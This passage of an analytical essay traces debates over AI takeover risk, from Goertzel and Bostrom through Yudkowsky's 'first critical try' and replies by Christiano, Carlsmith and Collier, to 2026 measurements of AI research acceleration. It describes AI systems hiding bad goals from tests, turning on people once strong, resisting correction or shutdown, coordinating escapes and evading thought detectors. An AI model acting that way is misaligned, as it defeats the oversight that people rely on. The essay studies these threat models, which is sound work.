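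Goertzel also argued that real minds develop. Children become interested in fundamentally different things as they grow up, and he expected AIs to outgrow their first goals in a similar way. OpenCog, his own open-source AI project, had explicit goals, but he thought they might serve only to get its intelligence started. He misdescribed his opponents when he listed as one of their core beliefs that an AI with human-friendly goals would probably modify itself until it no longer pursued them. That is closer to Goertzel's own view. Bostrom had argued that an AI would have reason to keep its final goals, and he feared that they would be the wrong ones.

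Goertzel's most telling complaint was that Bostrom repeatedly moved from "possible" to "quite likely" without much justification. One passage in the book describes a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days, in which "humanity's fate essentially depends on preparations previously put into place" and people lose the game before they notice anything unusual. Goertzel asked why there had to be a game to lose, since the same takeoff might produce an AI that helped people or ignored them. He was right that speed alone does not make the outcome bad. However, a fast takeoff that went well would also depend on earlier choices, so his point does not count against the claim that preparations decide the outcome.

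Goertzel applied the same standard to himself, admitting that he could not prove his intuition that AI was more likely to do good than harm. Bostrom had warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. Goertzel saw no reason to think this especially likely, and suggested that researchers study AIs below human level to find the conditions that produce it.

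Goertzel's two reassurances are in tension. He trusted AIs to treat people well partly because people would shape them, but he also expected AIs to leave their original goals behind. Both can be true only if something other than a goal survives from the early training. He suggested building AIs that are cooperative by nature and therefore open to feedback. If that trait lasts while the rest of the AI changes, then the persistence premise holds for the trait that matters most, and people still have to get it right at the start.

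## 2014 to 2026: from getting it right the first time to the first critical try

In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that people would probably get only one chance to solve the control problem, because an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences. Yudkowsky had told den Otter much the same in 2000, and in 2001 he had asked engineers to plan for no unrecoverable errors in the first AI to pass human level. His main reason was speed, since he expected the AI to be out of reach within days. Bostrom's reason, that the AI would resist correction, applies to a slow rise as well as a fast one, and Yudkowsky's later versions of the argument rely much more on resistance than on speed.

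### Failures that nobody can correct

In *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI also publishes on its website, Yudkowsky (2022) listed his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI is AI that can handle the full range of problems people can. In the third item, he says that people have to align AI, meaning give it the right goals, on the "first critical try". A try is critical when the AI is capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong, because then nobody is left to try again.

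Yudkowsky gave five examples of such an AI. In two of them, the AI improves itself or builds a smarter one on computers it has hacked. In the other three, it only needs to be able to design nanotechnology or manipulate people as if they were machinery. In 1998 he had thought the decisive threshold was the point where self-improvement begins to sustain itself. By 2022 he thought it was the point where an AI can do irreversible harm, and that self-improvement was one of several ways to reach it.

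He said he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought alignment was possible, and wrote that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of what such a textbook might contain comes from neural networks. For decades, most researchers built them with a complicated function that passed training signals poorly through many layers. Because their failures killed nobody, they had time to discover that a much simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, worked far better.

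A team could put off the critical try by building only weak AI, but this would not stop anyone else from building a strong one. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be too. He concluded that the leader must use its AI for some "pivotal" task that stops them from getting that far. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He did not recommend this, but thought it gave a rough idea of the power required, and he argued that any AI with that much power could also kill everyone. Like the Sysop of 2000, the pivotal task is meant to stop anyone from building a second, hostile AI.

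### From safe tests to dangerous conditions

Everything people learn before the critical try comes from AIs too weak to do irreversible harm. Developers train an AI by scoring its outputs and adjusting it, and they cannot do this with outputs that kill them. Good behaviour therefore has to carry over from conditions where people would survive a failure to conditions where they would not.

*AGI Ruin* gives several reasons to doubt that safety methods developed on weak AIs will work on strong ones. Some faults may appear only in a strong AI. An AI that knows it can defeat its makers faces a real choice about whether to do so, which no weaker AI has faced, and Yudkowsky doubted that training on a toy version of that choice would hold up in the real case. He also expected deliberate deception to appear late. Without better information, he guessed that about half of all faults would first appear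 after AIs had begun to deceive people. Researchers could try to produce the late faults early, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form and find fixes that still worked on much stronger systems.

He also argued that an AI's abilities carry over to new conditions better than its goals do. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but nothing in training corrects a goal that fits every training example and differs from the intended goal elsewhere. He cited human evolution as evidence. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet once people became clever enough, they invented contraception. By his count, this divergence came more than 40,000 years into humanity's 50,000-year rise, so an observer who had watched most of that rise would have had little warning.

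A simple calculation shows how a hidden fault limits what tests can establish. Suppose that a new AI has a 50 per cent chance of having good goals, a 40 per cent chance of having bad goals that show up in half of all tests, and a 10 per cent chance of having bad goals that it hides every time (the figures are only illustrative). If it passes ten tests, the probability that its goals are good becomes

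$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1} \approx 0.83.$$

Ten tests almost rule out the obvious kind of failure, but an AI with the hidden kind passes every test. A thousand more tests would therefore leave the chance of avoiding disaster at 0.83, which means about a one-in-six chance of disaster.

### What the argument no longer needs

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, presented the argument to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It includes a story in which an AI takes over the world. Max Harms, an alignment researcher and novelist, writes in his defence of the book, *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately chose an AI that cannot improve itself much until well after people have lost control, to show that the danger does not require an intelligence explosion.

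| Premise | As Yudkowsky held it in 2001 | What the later argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An AI probably becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours | AIs become dangerous faster than people can repair a failure |
| Single leader | One seed AI probably pulls ahead of everything else | One AI, or several between them, can defeat humanity |
| Non-convergence | Intelligence alone does not make an AI kind | The same, and training may produce goals that nobody chose |
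| Persistence | The AI keeps its supergoal, and nobody can change it | Nobody can regain control, even if the AI's goals later change |

Yudkowsky still thinks an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but he no longer rests his case on it. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he uses the fall of France in 1940 to explain why. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) In 1929, France had begun building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders. It left a gap at the Ardennes forest because its generals calculated that an army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give France time to bring up troops. The Germans got through fast enough to win. Their invasion was gradual, with one battalion crossing after another, but France could not rebuild its defences between battalions.

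The comparison makes the speed premise depend on whether the AI's rise takes less time than people need to understand and repair a failure. If they need three years, a two-year rise leaves too little time, just as a two-hour rise would. If they need six months, two years may be enough. A reader who commented on *Irretrievability* made the same point in terms of control engineering, saying that disaster comes when a system drifts off course faster than its controller can bring it back. The argument therefore still needs a speed premise, but a weaker one than in 2001.

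The single-leader premise has weakened in a similar way. In a passage Harms quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine thousands of superhuman AIs around the world, all waiting until they could successfully turn on people. The book's online notes describe whether one AI will dominate as a "hard call". *AGI Ruin* had already predicted that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out.

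The change to the persistence premise narrows the conclusion. In the 2001 argument, the first AI's supergoal determined whether the future would be good or bad. In the later argument, failure is still permanent, but a good AI secures a good future only if it or somebody else prevents a bad one from following. The bad AI doesn't have to keep its original goals forever, because if it kills everyone, a later change in its goals won't undo that.

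Yudkowsky had hoped in 2001 to reduce the danger of a first mistake with an AI that treated its programmers' corrections as evidence. Such a plan can fail if an error disables the means of correction. His example is Viking 1, a lander that NASA sent to Mars in 1975 and could update by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could never receive another. *AGI Ruin* adds that MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that lets people shut it down without itself trying to be shut down.

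### What people can learn from weaker AIs

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, had disputed the speed premise since well before *AGI Ruin*. In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), he argued that a slow takeoff was more likely than a breakthrough within a small group. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. This weaker AI would itself transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and armies almost as strong as the full version would. The full version would then arrive among rivals nearly as capable. Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay and then discussed it with Christiano in September 2021, but they did not settle their disagreement about sudden gains.

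Christiano responded to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which begins with nineteen points of agreement. He thought that AIs could well take power in an abrupt "coup" that people would have little opportunity to resist. He expected that once AI was having a large impact, the world would become unrecognisable within years rather than decades, and possibly within months. He also agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he rejected the claim that they cannot learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, and said that Yudkowsky often confused the two claims.

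Christiano gave several reasons to expect useful lessons. Developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually rises, so they don't have to jump from weak systems to strong ones. He expected AIs to get steadily better at research, much as human researchers do, so he did not regard the ability to self-improve as a crucial threshold. Training also favours AIs that do impressive things, which makes it hard for an AI to hide its abilities until it can build nanotechnology. And by the time AIs can double the pace of AI research, he expected them to greatly speed up alignment research too.

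Gradual training does not by itself remove the danger. If an AI's good behaviour has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each of a hundred small increases in ability, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving all of them. At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance is 90 per cent. Small steps help mainly because people can find and repair a fault before taking the next one, which they can no longer count on once an AI is able to prevent the repair.

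Christiano also objected to the guess that half of all faults would appear after deception. He thought researchers could study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they die whatever other faults exist, and if they solve it, they can go on to study the rest. The hidden faults therefore add little to the total risk. In the testing example, suppose researchers find a method that exposes nine in ten of the AIs that hide bad goals. An AI that passes both the tests and this check then has about a 98 per cent chance of having good goals. *AGI Ruin* partly answers this objection with the claim that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts also favours bad thoughts that the detector misses.

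Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the comparison with evolution. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thought that if the smartest friendly humans carefully bred people for friendliness in every generation, the process might not break down until far beyond present human abilities. Nobody has bred a species to be much more intelligent than its breeders, so this comparison doesn't settle the critical case either. Christiano claimed only that it supports a more tentative conclusion than Yudkowsky's.

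Yudkowsky answered these objections in *Irretrievability*. He wrote that he had never told people to learn nothing from earlier AIs or to rely on pure theory. He argued that they have to generalise from experiments on AIs that cannot kill them to AIs that can, and that the two situations differ. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because they can work out when stealing is worthwhile. He also described Mars Observer, a probe that NASA launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million. NASA knew the relevant physics, had experience with earlier probes and could test in vacuum chambers. But it lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapours had leaked past a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted.

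Yudkowsky has a good defence on the narrow question of what he had said. *AGI Ruin*'s item about the critical try states that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. Readers of *Irretrievability* argued about whether Christiano had misrepresented him. One wrote that the disagreement had to be about how much carries over from weak AIs to strong ones, and that nothing in the essay settled the amount. Another, who thought Christiano had misrepresented Yudkowsky, replied that a painter who asks whether this month's sales will cover the rent isn't helped by hearing that selling paintings brings in money. Both readers thus thought the amount was what mattered. Mars Observer shows that excellent knowledge can fall short, but most of the knowledge that went into it also went into probes that succeeded. Yudkowsky and Hanson had been in the same position in 1998,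 when they agreed on the mechanism of self-improvement but had no measurement of its strength.

Christiano conceded that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, which may matter more than the dispute over wording. If so, failures in the market will not force companies to solve alignment in time, and people could have most of the evidence they need before the critical try but press on without using it. He thought this made the problem vastly harder for institutions, though not much harder scientifically.

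### Whether there has to be a critical try

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, pointed out in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) that drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because a drinker killed by poison can't learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this, because the water is very unlikely to be poisoned. Engineers also sometimes succeed at hard things the first time, as they did with the Moon landing, by practising under similar conditions with lower stakes. Knowing that there is only one try is therefore not enough to judge how likely it is to fail. A reader of *Irretrievability* similarly noted that the war of 1940 was a single try for Germany too, and Germany's plan worked.

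Carlsmith used Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage to define the critical try as the first point at which AIs could disempower all humans if they tried. People's survival would then depend on the AIs' motives. Carlsmith distinguished four ways of reaching that point.

| Kind of advantage | What would be enough for a takeover | Carlsmith's view of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries, without help from others | Possible, and worth working towards |
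| Coordinated | Several AIs try together | Harder |
| Short-term correlated | Many AIs seek power within a short period, without a joint plan | Harder still |
| Long-term correlated | Many AIs seek power over a long period, without a joint plan | Easier than the short-term kind |

People can prevent the unilateral kind by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI. But they may need superintelligent defenders to stop a superintelligent hacker, and the hacker and defenders together might be able to overpower everyone. Carlsmith thought people might delay this by giving AIs no private channels to coordinate through and by using defences that are not agents. Closing the channels does not help if a war or a disaster gives many AIs a reason to seize power at the same time. If two AIs escape six months apart, people have time to deal with the first before the second escapes,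 but they may not manage if both escape in the same week.

Carlsmith's analysis bears directly on Yudkowsky's old forecast of a single winner. If one AI pulls far ahead, its first takeover attempt is also the last, whereas people can learn from a lone AI's failed attempt if power stays spread out. Yudkowsky replied to such proposals in *Irretrievability*, though he did not name Carlsmith. He argued that if a scheme for balancing AIs against one another fails, everyone dies and nobody can try another. He expected superintelligences to negotiate a bargain that suited all of them, and he saw no reason why it should spare the Earth. He is right that the scheme as a whole still has to work the first time, but a balance that has defeated several lone attempts gives people some evidence of how well it holds, though not of what would happen if all the AIs turned on them at once.

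Carlsmith also noted that a first critical try can have successors, because somebody may later build a more powerful AI that could also take over. Even if each try is safer than the last, humanity's long-run survival depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the chance of disaster is 1/2 on the first try, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on, humanity has a 1 per cent chance of surviving 99 tries, and that chance approaches zero as the tries continue. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, humanity has a 50 per cent chance of surviving an endless series of tries.

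Yudkowsky's pivotal task is meant to end this series at the first success. Christiano thought the search for such a task was misguided, because aligned AIs could lower the risk without any single decisive act. They could do alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly and take up the opportunities that a hostile AI would need for explosive growth. Christiano added that a company powerful enough to stop all other AI projects could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Hanson had given a similar warning in 2008 about announcing plans for a takeover.

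### The dispute over the 2025 book

Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* noted that Yudkowsky and Soares spend little time forecasting how quickly AGI will appear and evolve, although they are confident about the result. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, thought this was a serious gap. In *More Was Possible*, she argued that their case depends on a fast takeoff, which they barely introduce and never defend.

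Collier thought the sentence "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test" relied on an unstated claim that present AIs are too different from a superintelligence for people to learn anything about it from them. She wrote that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, people will have more than one shot. She added that Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it had spent plenty of time there. She disagreed with Yudkowsky, who had told her in response to an earlier version of the review that he did not believe his arguments depended on a fast takeoff.

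Harms replied with the example of a newly detected asteroid heading for Earth. People have spacecraft and know a good deal about flying them, but they would still get only one attempt to deflect the asteroid. Similarly, a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails may teach people something useful without giving them experience of an AI strong enough to succeed. He also objected to equating "continuous" with "slow". *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might develop, extends existing trends and still ends in an intelligence explosion that kills everyone. Collier had cited the same forecast because its competing AIs grow more powerful over years and give people many chances to catch them.

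Collier answered in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She conceded that she had overstated her point about runaway self-improvement. She still held that the book's scenario makes no sense without a radical break between the first AGI and the systems before it.

Continuous progress does not give people a second chance after an AI has taken over, so Collier's conclusion that there is more than one shot does not follow. But it can give them many chances to prepare. To get from a single try to the near-certain death of everyone, as in the book's title, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that this preparation will fall far short. A sudden break between AI systems would be one reason to expect that. Without one, they have to rely on the difficulty of alignment itself, including the faults that AIs might hide and the ways their goals might fail to carry over.

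Collier also found the book's use of modern AI odd. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have alien goals partly because companies grow them through training instead of writing their goals by hand. But Yudkowsky had already drawn the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to build AIs by hand. If the conclusion holds either way, the fact about training adds little support for it. She thought it might even count against him, because developers train these systems on human writing, which is full of human values. Yudkowsky's usual answer is that an AI can understand human values without having them.

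The philosopher William MacAskill and the book's defenders also disagreed about whether having only one try makes failure nearly certain. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to be more than 90 per cent confident in everything that would have to be true for a race to superintelligence to be safe, which leaves at least a 10 per cent chance of ruin. MacAskill responded that he had not disputed a 10 per cent chance, and that this was not what the book argued for. His own estimate of the risk from an AI takeover ran from 1 to 40 per cent, and he too wanted to slow an intelligence explosion. A 10 per cent chance of irreversible ruin is reason enough for drastic precautions, but it does not justify the book's confidence that failure is nearly certain.

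This difference affects policy. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. The largest training runs use tens of thousands. Collier thought the limit would wreck the world economy. Harms pointed out that eight such chips cost more than $200,000 and that few people keep them at home. MacAskill favoured a wide range of partial measures, many of them cheap. People who think each measure lowers the risk a little will want all of them, but those who think the chance of disaster would still be near 100 per cent will see little point in anything short of a ban.

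### The Extropians in January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Yudkowsky, Max More, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, a futurist with a background in neuroscience, met online to debate the future of AI. All four were veterans of the Extropians list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer says he is firmly pro-AI, describes the discussion as a revival of the list's old arguments. Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said he might have invented the paperclip example, which Bostrom made famous.

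Yudkowsky and More had almost swapped positions. In 1998 More had expected a gradual surge, and Yudkowsky had wanted a superintelligence as soon as possible. Now More stressed the danger of *not* building AGI, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and AGI could help. Brian Atkins had used the same argument for Yudkowsky's own institute in 2001. It is still most persuasive to someone who thinks the risk of extinction is small or that delay would do little to reduce it.

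Yudkowsky described Friendly AI as a failed project. In 2001 he had planned an AI with a goal system that its programmers would design and understand. He now argued that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are "black boxes" whose inner workings nobody can inspect, and that a superintelligence made by the same methods would kill everyone. Other participants saw these models as tools for building something else, perhaps a transparent AI that reasons like a scientist. A transparent design would make tests on weak systems more informative, because researchers could check an AI's reasons as well as its behaviour. But people would first have to trust the opaque models used to build it. Billy Brown's 1998 proposal to use a limited AI to write better ones had a similar weakness.

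The others also preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to what Mindplex calls Yudkowsky's demand for perfect safety. That description does not fit *AGI Ruin*, in which he settled for better than even odds of avoiding a billion deaths. He doubts that the layers would fail independently. Five independent safeguards that each miss one disaster in five would all miss the same disaster in only about one case in 3,000. But if a superintelligence can get past all of them by the same means, they are little better than one.

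Vita-More worried less about differences in values. "We're all good people," she told the others, who she said had known each other for decades without being aligned. People with different values do often live together peacefully, but none of the four could kill everyone else, and under Carlsmith's definition a try becomes critical only when an AI is able to do that. Some participants suggested that people might keep up by enhancing their own brains or merging with AI, as Samantha Atkins had similarly hoped in 2001. Yudkowsky was still sceptical.

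He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He said he would call the treaty a success if humanity survived, even if it started a conventional war. In 2001 he had opposed giving up AI because he thought small groups, and eventually a lone hacker, would be able to build it. The treaty can work only while dangerous AI needs buildings large enough for other countries to find, and only if those countries have time to act before the AI can stop them. It would be almost useless against the seed AI he described in 2001, which could spread through poorly defended computers on the internet and become superintelligent within hours.

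## 2023 to 2026: speed, a single leader and lasting goals in real AI systems

In 1998 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the speed of self-improvement without any measurements of it. Researchers now have some, but they come from large language models, which, unlike the seed AI that the Extropians imagined, do not rewrite themselves while they run. People at a company use one model to write software, produce training data and run experiments for the next one, so each round of improvement depends on staff, chips and a training run.

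### Better software on the same chips

The clearest recent model of a runaway comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the supply of chips stayed the same. Making more chips requires factories, but researchers can get more out of existing chips by improving what Eth and Davidson call software: training methods, program designs and data.

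Their simplest example starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the AI needs only half as much computing power, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If instead the second doubling takes three papers and each later one takes 50% more papers than the one before, the second doubling takes a month and a half and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then eight months. This is Yudkowsky's 1996 doubling series with software in place of chips and an allowance for rising difficulty.

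Outside this example, they describe the balance with a number *r*, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. Each software doubling then needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. Twice as many AIs are available to do the work, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}.$$

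Doublings speed up if *r* is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1, much as *k* separated a runaway from a bottleneck in the calculations about 1998. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month. Eth and Davidson work through *r* = 0.7 and *r* = 3, and the other rows use the same formula.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | Length of the tenth doubling |
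|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years | 14 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | 1 month |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months | 11 days |
| 3 | 0.63 | 80 days | 11 hours |

With *r* at 3, progress starts slowly enough for people to notice the change from month to month, but it ends up far too fast for them to manage. A hard takeoff could therefore be the last stretch of a process that began months earlier. Even the fizzle, with *r* at 0.7, begins with software improving about thirtyfold in ten months. Eth and Davidson put that in the same range as the yearly progress of the best AI systems when they wrote. If people needed several years to repair a serious failure, that pace would be fast enough for Yudkowsky's later argument.

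Researchers can estimate *r* before AI research is automated, because human research has a value of *r* too. If software doubles twice a year while the total research effort doubles once, *r* is 2. If the effort doubles three times a year instead, *r* is about 0.67. Eth and Davidson judged that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, with further gains from new abilities. They used the number of human researchers as a measure of effort and found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which puts *r* above 1.

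That is a rough version of the measurement Hanson wanted in 1998. The studies they drew on found that the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved every 16 months in image recognition, every 8 months in language models and every 25 days in the video game Dota. Researchers also had more and more chips for their experiments during those years. If some of the progress came from the extra chips, *r* on fixed hardware would be lower than it appears from the record.

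Eth and Davidson take this obstacle seriously. Millions of AI researchers would have to share the same machines, and they can settle many questions only by running an experiment. Training each new generation can also take months. With *r* at 3, the fourth doubling takes about eight days, which is impossible if every doubling needs a three-month training run. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need. But if developers halve the computing power that training requires, they can train the same model in half the time or a stronger model in the same time, not both in full. Some improvements, such as better tools or instructions for a model, need no new training run, though nobody knows how much progress these could produce by themselves.

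The size of the first jump is uncertain too. The chips that train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. But if an early AI system doing research needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

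### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their ability with a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which a model succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

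Steady exponential growth has a constant doubling time, while in a runaway the doubling time would keep shrinking. METR's original paper of March 2025 put the doubling time at about seven months, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an exponential curve fitted the data up to then much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. The doubling time has since roughly halved. This is consistent with the early part of a runaway, but also with a single improvement in training methods followed by steady growth at the new rate.

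METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people really need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

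A horizon of 27 hours also doesn't mean that a model can replace a researcher for three working days. METR compares its human testers to new employees or freelancers who know nothing about the project, and most of its tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. Real research requires deciding what is worth doing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and that its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

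Other evidence points to the same weakness. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training by trial and error easy. Epoch AI warned that the speed-up might not extend to other work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how their colleagues gave six models eleven tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to find out whether AI could replace them, and the verdict was "not yet".

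Even a small amount of remaining human work limits the speed of research. Suppose that AI does 95 per cent of research instantly and people do the other 5 per cent as fast as they do now. If all the researchers move to that 5 per cent, twenty times as many people work on it, so research goes at most twenty times faster. That would still transform the field, but the feedback loop in the Forethought model takes full effect only when AI can do the last 5 per cent too.

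### Faster research at Anthropic, and a steady trend at Google

METR has also tried to measure the feedback directly. In a pilot experiment, it randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both made by the company Anthropic. Each participant had eight hours to make a training program run faster. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment isolates the effect of a better model, but only on one task whose result is easy to measure.

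In the broadest study, METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the increase. If so, AI alone had raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

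This is strong evidence that AI can speed up AI research, which Yudkowsky had to assume in 1998, but it does not establish that *r* is above 1. AI assistance can double the speed of research once, after which progress continues at the new rate, just as a better microscope speeds up biology without making it keep accelerating. To detect a runaway, METR would have to find that earlier gains were making research still faster. Anthropic's staff also still did part of the work, whereas Eth and Davidson assume that AI does all of it with a fixed number of chips.

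Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more alarmed than METR. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. He acknowledged that Anthropic had withheld the analysis of bottlenecks, and that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

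Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Google's internal measure of ability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed its newest model's unusually high score to more computing power and greater effort by the organisation.

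A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing abilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. It also cites figures from the October report, in which the share of code changes where AI did most of the work rose from about 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September. About 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

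Kavukcuoglu and the October report can both be right. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may contribute a great deal and still only keep progress at its old pace, as faster computers did in chip design. Or code written in September may not yet have affected the models that Google measured. But if AI's share of the coding doubled in five months and the trend did not change, writing code was probably not what held Google's research back.

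The evidence of 2026 supports a faster rise than Hanson expected from the history of tools, but it includes no takeoff in hours or weeks. It is little help in predicting what would happen after full automation, where the Forethought model starts. That model includes both Hanson's objection that the best ideas come first and Yudkowsky's reply that a smarter AI can find new ones. The outcome still depends on which effect is stronger.

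### Several leaders, a few months apart

The single-leader premise looks weak on current rankings alone. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026 with 169 points each, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 166. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Google was less than three months behind.

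In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, a lead of about four months by the same calculation. Eight days later Epoch AI reported that a new OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was roughly level with it. On another index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's best large model also caught up, rising from 30 points to 53 in a little over seven months to draw level with GPT-6 Astra.

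Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI found that on cybersecurity tasks, the best of them matched the leading closed models of six or seven months earlier. In 2001 Yudkowsky worried that a lone hacker would build a seed AI. Today someone is more likely to download a model about as capable as a large company's from half a year earlier, though they would still lack the company's chips.

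All this fits Hanson's view that ideas leak and competitors stay close. But we can't infer from this whether they would stay close in a fast takeoff, because the same lead in months can mean very different leads in ability. In the Forethought model, suppose two companies follow the same path one month apart, and the leader's software has improved a thousandfold. If *r* is 0.7, the leader's software is only 4 per cent better than the follower's. If *r* is 1, it is twice as good, at 1.2 it is six times as good, and at 3 it is about 240 times as good. A one-month gap is trivial in the first case but might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage in the last, and a gap of eight days could matter too.

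Published scores may also misrepresent the gap because they cover only released models. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says companies keep stronger models for themselves and run them with vastly more computing power than the public can use. A company that automated its research might have good reason to delay a release, and its rivals would then be comparing their models with an old one.

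Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment are some evidence about leaks as well. Anthropic said they were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Yudkowsky predicted in 2008 that whoever was ahead would keep its methods to itself. The redactions show that Anthropic is trying to do this, and that it thinks rivals could use what it knows, so any advantage from that knowledge depends on keeping it secret.

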